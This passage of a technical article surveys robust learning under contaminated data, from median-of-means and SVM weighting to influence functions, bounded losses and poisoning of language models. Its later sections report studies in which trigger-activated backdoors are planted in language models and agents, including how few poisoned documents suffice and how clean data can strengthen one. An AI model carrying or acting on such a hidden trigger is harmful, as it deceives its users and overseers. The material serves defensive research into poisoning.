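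Median-of-means makes an average more robust by splitting the sample at random into blocks, averaging each block and taking the median of those averages. Each bad point can affect only one block, so if 10,000 points include 100 bad ones and are split into 250 blocks of 40, at least 150 blocks contain no bad points.

De Juan and Mazuelas (2025) prove, in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, that for data with finite variance the median-of-means estimator's error has the best possible order, √η, when the contaminated fraction η is at most 40%. When the data have light tails, its error can be of order η^(2/3), while the trimmed mean achieves η√log(1/η). At η = 1% these are about 0.05 and 0.02, ignoring constants. The difference comes from skewed data, for which the median of the block averages differs from the mean. Larger blocks reduce the skew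 of these averages, but bad points then contaminate a larger share of the blocks. For a class of symmetric distributions, the median-of-means error falls to order η.

These results apply to estimating a single number. Applying median-of-means to each feature separately has the same problem as the feature medians in the first example.

### Weights that limit the variance

For an ordinary SVM, Talwar's theorem tolerates malicious noise only up to order γ, because planted inputs of full length can all pull in the most harmful direction. Shen weakens this pull by weighting the examples before training:

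1. Remove inputs that are much longer than clean ones could be.
2. Find weights qᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to at least (1 − ξ)n and satisfy (1/n) Σ qᵢ (v·xᵢ)² ≤ σ̄² for every unit vector v.
3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss Σ qᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ.

Here ξ is an upper limit on the share of bad examples, and σ̄² is a limit that clean data would meet. The second step is a linear program, so it is efficient to solve.

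The second step limits the total pull of the planted examples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ηn planted examples pull in any direction v with a force of at most

√(ηn) · √(Σ qᵢ (v·xᵢ)²) ≤ √η σ̄ n.

As in Talwar's proof, the clean examples exert an opposing force of order ργn, where ρ is the pancake density and γ is the margin. In Shen's setting, as the dimension grows, σ̄ and γ shrink at the same rate, so the margin cancels and the tolerated noise rate is a constant that depends on ρ.

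In the earlier example of two clouds, each 0.1 from the boundary in 10,000 dimensions, planting 10% of the data at distance 1 on the wrong side reversed the SVM's direction. When v points across the boundary, (v·x)² averages 0.0101 over the clean examples, and Shen's formula sets the limit at twice that, 0.0202. The planted examples alone would contribute 0.1 at full weight. Any weights that keep the average within this limit reduce the planted examples' pull on the SVM from 0.1n to at most about 0.012n. The clean examples keep a pull of more than 0.07n, so the SVM points the right way again.

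Shen's proof guarantees much less than this. In this example, it covers a noise rate of only about 0.35%, while Talwar's theorem covers about 2%. In the version with a million features, Shen's figure is still 0.35%, but Talwar's falls to 0.2%. The proofs therefore show an advantage for the weights only when the margin is very small.

The general theorem allows up to 64 clouds and holds for noise rates up to 2⁻³², or about one bad example in four billion, though the last step of the proof gives 2⁻²⁸, or about one in 268 million. Shen made little effort to optimise the constant but notes that this approach cannot bring it close to one half.

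The theorem also requires a margin of at least 16 log(2/ε)/√d for a target error ε, while each cloud has a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in any direction. For a 1% error, every clean point must therefore lie at least 85 of these standard deviations from the boundary. With 10,000 features and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires more than 200 trillion examples. The theorem shows that tolerating a constant noise rate is possible in principle, but nobody could use it to certify a real classifier.

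Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, reduce the data needed when only s of the d features matter, so that the sample size grows with s² and a power of log d instead of with d. They prove that their method tolerates a noise rate of 2⁻²⁸. They write that more careful constants would raise this to 2⁻⁹/k² for k clouds, or 0.05% for two clouds, but they leave out the details.

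### What higher moments add

The factor √η in Shen's bound is much larger than η. At η = 0.01%, √η is 1%. Li shows that weights based on variance alone cannot do better in general.

Suppose the clean data have variance 1 in some direction, and an attacker places a fraction η = 0.01% of the data 100 standard deviations out. This moves the mean by 0.01, or √η, but raises the variance only to 2, so a limit of twice the clean variance would not catch it. The fourth moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, reveals the attack because it is 3 for clean normal data and the planted points add 10,000.

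Li's algorithm therefore limits the average of (v·x)^(2t) instead of (v·x)². With t = 1 this is Shen's method, and t = 2 uses fourth moments. The planted examples' remaining pull is at most of order

t η^(1 − 1/2t) σ̄ n.

The exponent approaches 1 as t grows, but the factor t counteracts the effect. The table omits σ̄n and a constant that is the same in every row.

| t | Highest moment used | η^(1 − 1/2t) at η = 1% | With the factor t, η = 1% | With the factor t, η = 0.01% |
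|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2nd | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 4th | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 6th | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | 10th | 0.016 | 0.079 | 0.0013 |

At η = 1%, the bound stops improving after the fourth moment. At η = 0.01%, it keeps improving past that point, but the computing time grows like n raised to a multiple of t. With 10,000 features, even t = 2 involves a matrix with about 50 million rows. The tolerated noise rate never exceeds ρ/4, however large t is.

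Fourth moments also make the method harsher on small genuine groups. In Li's proof that variance is not enough, the clean data include two small, distant clusters, and the attacker plants half as many examples again in the same places. No weighting can tell the planted examples from the honest ones there. A strict limit on the fourth moment does remove the attacker's influence, but only by discarding the honest members of both clusters too. (Li states the moment condition behind the algorithm for any number of clouds, but a small, distant cloud like these violates it. The condition is safe for a few large clouds.)

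Li also explains why Shen's method needs a wider margin for a smaller target error. Any method that relies on a fixed number of moments has little information about the far tails, where the last few errors occur, so reaching a smaller error requires either more moments or better separated data.

These limits apply to methods that compute their weights once, from a fixed number of moments. Other kinds of algorithm, such as those that filter the data repeatedly, could do better. Li cites a 2025 result by Klivans and colleagues, who use iterative filtering to reach an error of 2η plus an arbitrarily small amount, without any margin. At η = 1% that is just over 2%, but their proof requires normally distributed inputs.

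## Applying these methods to neural networks

The guarantees discussed so far concern models that combine fixed features linearly and have a convex training problem. A neural network learns its features from the same data as the rest of its parameters, and its training problem is not convex. Some of the methods still help with networks, but most of the proofs don't apply.

### Why weight decay gives no guarantee

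The proof of the η/λ bound relies on the curvature that the SVM's penalty adds to the objective. In a network with more than one layer, weight decay, the usual penalty on the squared weights, does not necessarily add curvature.

The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, so f(x) = uvx, and the penalty is λ(u² + v²). For a given product w = uv, the penalty is smallest when u and v have equal magnitude, where it equals 2λ|w|. Like the lasso penalty, this is linear in w on either side of zero, so it adds no curvature away from zero.

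Suppose λ = 0.1 and there are 1,000 training examples, 601 with y·x = 1 and 399 with y·x = −1. An attacker changes two labels in the larger group, so the groups now have 599 and 401 examples.

| Model | w before | w after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM without an intercept | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Two-layer network with hinge loss and weight decay | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The η/λ bound allows a change of 0.02. The SVM stays within this limit, but the network changes by fifty times that amount and loses all its predictions. Training a larger network can also end at many different solutions, and a small change in the data can affect which one it reaches.

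Networks whose features hardly change during training behave like kernel methods. But Zhilin Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems about them may not explain networks that learn their features.

The bound holds again if the features are frozen. One can remove the last layer of an already trained network, scale the remaining network's outputs to length at most one, and train an SVM on them. Replacing a share η of the SVM's training examples then moves any score by at most η/λ.

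However, this protects only against corruption that enters after the features were learned. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the original network so that any image with a small sticker gets the features of a typical stop sign. An SVM trained on clean images will then label any image with the sticker a stop sign. The bound still holds, since η is zero and the SVM is unchanged, but it only compares SVMs that use the same bad features.

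### Influence functions for deep networks

In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions from robust statistics to neural networks. By their approximation, removing a training example z changes the loss on a test example by about

(1/n) ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. As in Christmann and Steinwart's formula for kernels, the example's pull counts for more where the objective is flatter.

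The formula works very well for convex models. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) describe its predictions as near-perfect for many reweightings of the data. But the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, and that retraining without z would end at a nearby one. Deep networks often violate both assumptions. Their weights can also move in many directions without changing the loss, in which case H has no inverse. And for a network with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute in full.

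Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi tested the approximation in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021). The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Weight decay was important for good estimates in some networks, so the penalty can make a network easier to analyse even where it provides no guarantees.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and colleagues also found that influence estimates poorly matched the results of retraining without an example. The estimates more closely matched how the network would respond if it were adjusted for the missing example while its weights and predictions were kept near their current values. Such estimates can still help find mislabelled examples. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which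 influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid using H. They fix the random initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the trained model depends only on how much weight each example gets. They then differentiate through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much computation as training itself, even for large runs, and almost perfectly predicts the effect of removing data. One calculation gives the influence of every training example on one chosen output.

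The scores describe only the training run on which they were computed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that rankings of the training data may not carry over to another random seed, and that the scores are valid only for some training recipes. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on language models did not check whether high-scoring texts had the relevant property. A text may score highly because of some other feature it shares with the test question.

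Someone who suspects poisoning can best use these methods to decide which documents to read first. The methods start from a known bad output, so they cannot find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried. They can also miss a large group of similar documents. If 250 planted documents all train the model to behave the same way, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, and adding up the 250 tiny effects will then underestimate the group's combined effect.

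### Adversarial training

To protect a network against small input changes, adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the loss of θ at (x + δ, y) ].

Unlike a linear model, a neural network has no exact formula for the inner maximum, so one has to search for it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves each input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within distance ε of the original if necessary, and repeats. The training algorithm then updates the weights using these altered inputs. With ten search steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

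The search may miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. Researchers therefore compare networks by their accuracy under a fixed set of strong attacks. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on clean images but fail almost completely under such attacks. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under attack and about 94% on clean images. Extrapolating from their experiments, they expect accuracy under attack to level off at around 90%, however large the networks become.

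Whether adversarial training also helps against poisoned training data depends on what the attacker changed. If the attacker moved every training input by at most ε and left the labels alone, each original input lies within ε of its poisoned version, so the search around the poisoned version covers it. The worst-case loss on the poisoned data is therefore at least as high as the ordinary loss on the clean data, and reducing the worst-case loss keeps the ordinary loss low. Lue Tao and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Better Safe Than Sorry* and recommend adversarial training against such attacks.

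The argument does not cover planted examples or changed labels. Adversarial training can make networks easier to backdoor, as Cheng-Hsin Weng, Yan-Ting Lee and Shan-Hung Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. A likely reason is that the training teaches a network to rely on features that small perturbations cannot erase, and a conspicuous trigger is such a feature.

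### A bounded loss for networks

The standard loss for networks with several classes is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives an example's label. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a network trained for long enough tends to memorise wrong labels. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) replaces cross-entropy with a family of bounded losses meant to resist both wrong labels and adversarial inputs.

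The family has two settings, β and ω. (Jana and Ghosh write λ for the second.) With A = 1 + ω(1 − β) and B = β − ω(1 − β), the loss is

(1/A) Σ pⱼ^(1+β) − ((1 + β)/(AB)) p^B + 1/B,

where the sum runs over all classes. With β = 0.05 and ω = −0.8, A is 0.24 and B is 0.81. The loss is then zero when p = 1 and never exceeds 5.4.

The label enters the loss only through p^B, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. Apart from a constant, the gradient of this term is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^B. An example whose label has a probability of 0.5 keeps 57% of its gradient, and one at 0.01 keeps 2.4%. Labels with very low probability therefore have little effect on training, much as distant points have little effect on a redescending estimator.

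Jana and Ghosh derive the influence function for an unusual input. It is again the product of a bounded factor from the loss and the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, which may grow without limit. In their small examples, this gradient grows in proportion to the input with ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged, but stays bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off. With suitable settings, the influence of extreme inputs still stayed limited in all their examples.

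The theorem also doesn't cover the most dangerous case, in which an attacker plants an unusual input with a wrong label. It assumes that only the distribution of the inputs is contaminated and that their labels still follow the true rule. A separate theorem bounds the harm from random label errors. With ten classes, 40% wrong labels and the settings above, the expected loss on clean data is at most 0.6 above its minimum.

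Jana and Ghosh replaced a share of the training labels at random and measured accuracy on clean images. The table gives results for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes in ten categories.

| Loss | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89% | 74% | 65% | 62% |
| Cross-entropy without the worst 20% of examples | 31% | 86% | 71% | 63% |
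| Generalised cross-entropy, an older bounded loss | 88% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| rSDNet (β = 0.05, ω = −0.8) | 87% | 86% | 85% | 84% |

The two bounded losses did about equally well. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, rSDNet reached 53% accuracy and the older bounded loss 47%. Trimming 20% of the examples from clean Fashion-MNIST data severely reduced accuracy, probably because it removed categories the network had not yet learned.

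Down-weighting can cause the same problem, since examples the network already fits influence training more than those it has yet to learn. With β = 0 and ω = −0.8, rSDNet reached only 19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 68% for cross-entropy. Jana and Ghosh recommend β of at most 0.1 and ω between −1 and −0.5, but even in this range one setting reached 37% accuracy when 10% of labels were wrong and 54% when 40% were wrong. They suggest choosing the settings by cross-validation, which is reasonable for random errors but can favour settings that fit the bad examples if someone has planted them.

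The evidence on adversarial inputs is much weaker. Jana and Ghosh trained networks on images of handwritten digits that they had perturbed using a separate, smaller network, so no network faced an attack designed for it. A network trained with cross-entropy loss on images perturbed by projected gradient descent (PGD) classified 99.5% of new PGD images correctly but only 65% of clean ones. Ordinary training gives about 98% accuracy on clean digits, so the perturbations probably revealed the labels.

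rSDNet had no clear advantage over cross-entropy in these tests. After PGD training, its accuracy on clean images was between 57% and 64%, slightly below that of cross-entropy, while trimming the worst-fitted examples lowered it to between 41% and 47%. (The text of the paper gives a best value of 65.8%, which does not appear in its table.) For another attack, by Carlini and Wagner, the accuracies on clean and attacked images agree to four decimal places for every loss. Most of the older losses also have exactly the same accuracy as in the experiment without any attack, so this attack probably left the images unchanged.

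### Poisoning language models

Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model with a smaller data set. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

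They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage, survives the later ones. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command when the trigger was present.

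| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of unpoisoned models. Models of all sizes were trained on the same text, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison.

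But these attacks used about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Even 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models write gibberish. So even if the number of documents needed for one behaviour is nearly constant, we can't assume the same number will work for another, especially if that behaviour has to survive further training.

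### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

A linear SVM shows how a number can matter more than a percentage. Suppose a spam filter gives ordinary spam a score of 1, and an attacker plants m spam messages that contain a rare word and carry the label "legitimate". No clean message contains the word, so no clean message pulls on its weight. Only the penalty holds it back. If the word's feature has the value 0.5, and the clean data keep the other weights in place, spam with the word gets a score of

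1 − 0.25 m C, which equals 1 − 0.125 η/λ.

With C fixed at 0.01, the attacker needs just over 400 messages, whether the filter learns from ten thousand or a million. With λ fixed at 0.005, the attacker needs just over 4% of the data, which is 400 messages out of ten thousand but 40,000 out of a million. So the way regularisation strength changes with data set size determines whether the number or the fraction of the attacker's messages matters. Language models differ from SVMs, but their clean training text also contains little or nothing that contradicts a rare trigger.

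Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, requested under other names or none, the model answered in German for 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

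A similar effect occurred in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 poisoned images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The trained network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that regularisation causes this, and illustrate it with ridge regression. In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task (continuing a list of numbers) always occur together, so either could explain the hidden behaviour. The penalty favours the feature that needs the smaller weight, which is the task because it makes up most of the input. Clean examples of the same task rule out that explanation and leave the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples of exactly the same kind, the share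 of the behaviour that the trigger evokes is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)),

where a and c express how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger. With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean ones gives 76%. With only 250 poisoned examples and the same clean data, the share is 14%, and no amount of clean data can raise it much further.

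The formula is a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough for another model without any clean data, or why the effect in the German experiment disappeared with a simpler training algorithm. In other experiments, clean data weakened the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing it in can reduce an attack's success if the defender has enough trusted data. Still, training a model on a suspicious batch alone is not a safe test of it. A safer test would also train a model on the batch mixed with the data that will accompany it.

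### What a percentage still measures

The fraction of bad data remains the natural measure for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with increasing shares of random corruption and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned fraction η.

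The exponent is informative because influence functions predict its value. If the training problem is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, a small fraction η of poisoned data moves the weights by an amount proportional to η. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to η², and a tenfold reduction in poison reduces the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues observed exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. In a solvable regression model with heavy-tailed data, they obtain such exponents from a limit on extreme values that adapts to the amount of poison. For one choice of tails, the exponent is 1.5 when data are plentiful. It falls to 0.67 when the number of features grows with the number of examples, so removing nine tenths of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of less than five.

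Measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training set can make the risk of a backdoor look small. If 250 poisoned documents are enough whatever the size of the training set, the breakdown point, defined as the smallest poisoned fraction that makes the trigger work, falls towards zero as the set grows. Claims about how much poisoning a language model tolerates should therefore include the number of poisoned documents, the size of the training set and the behaviour tested.
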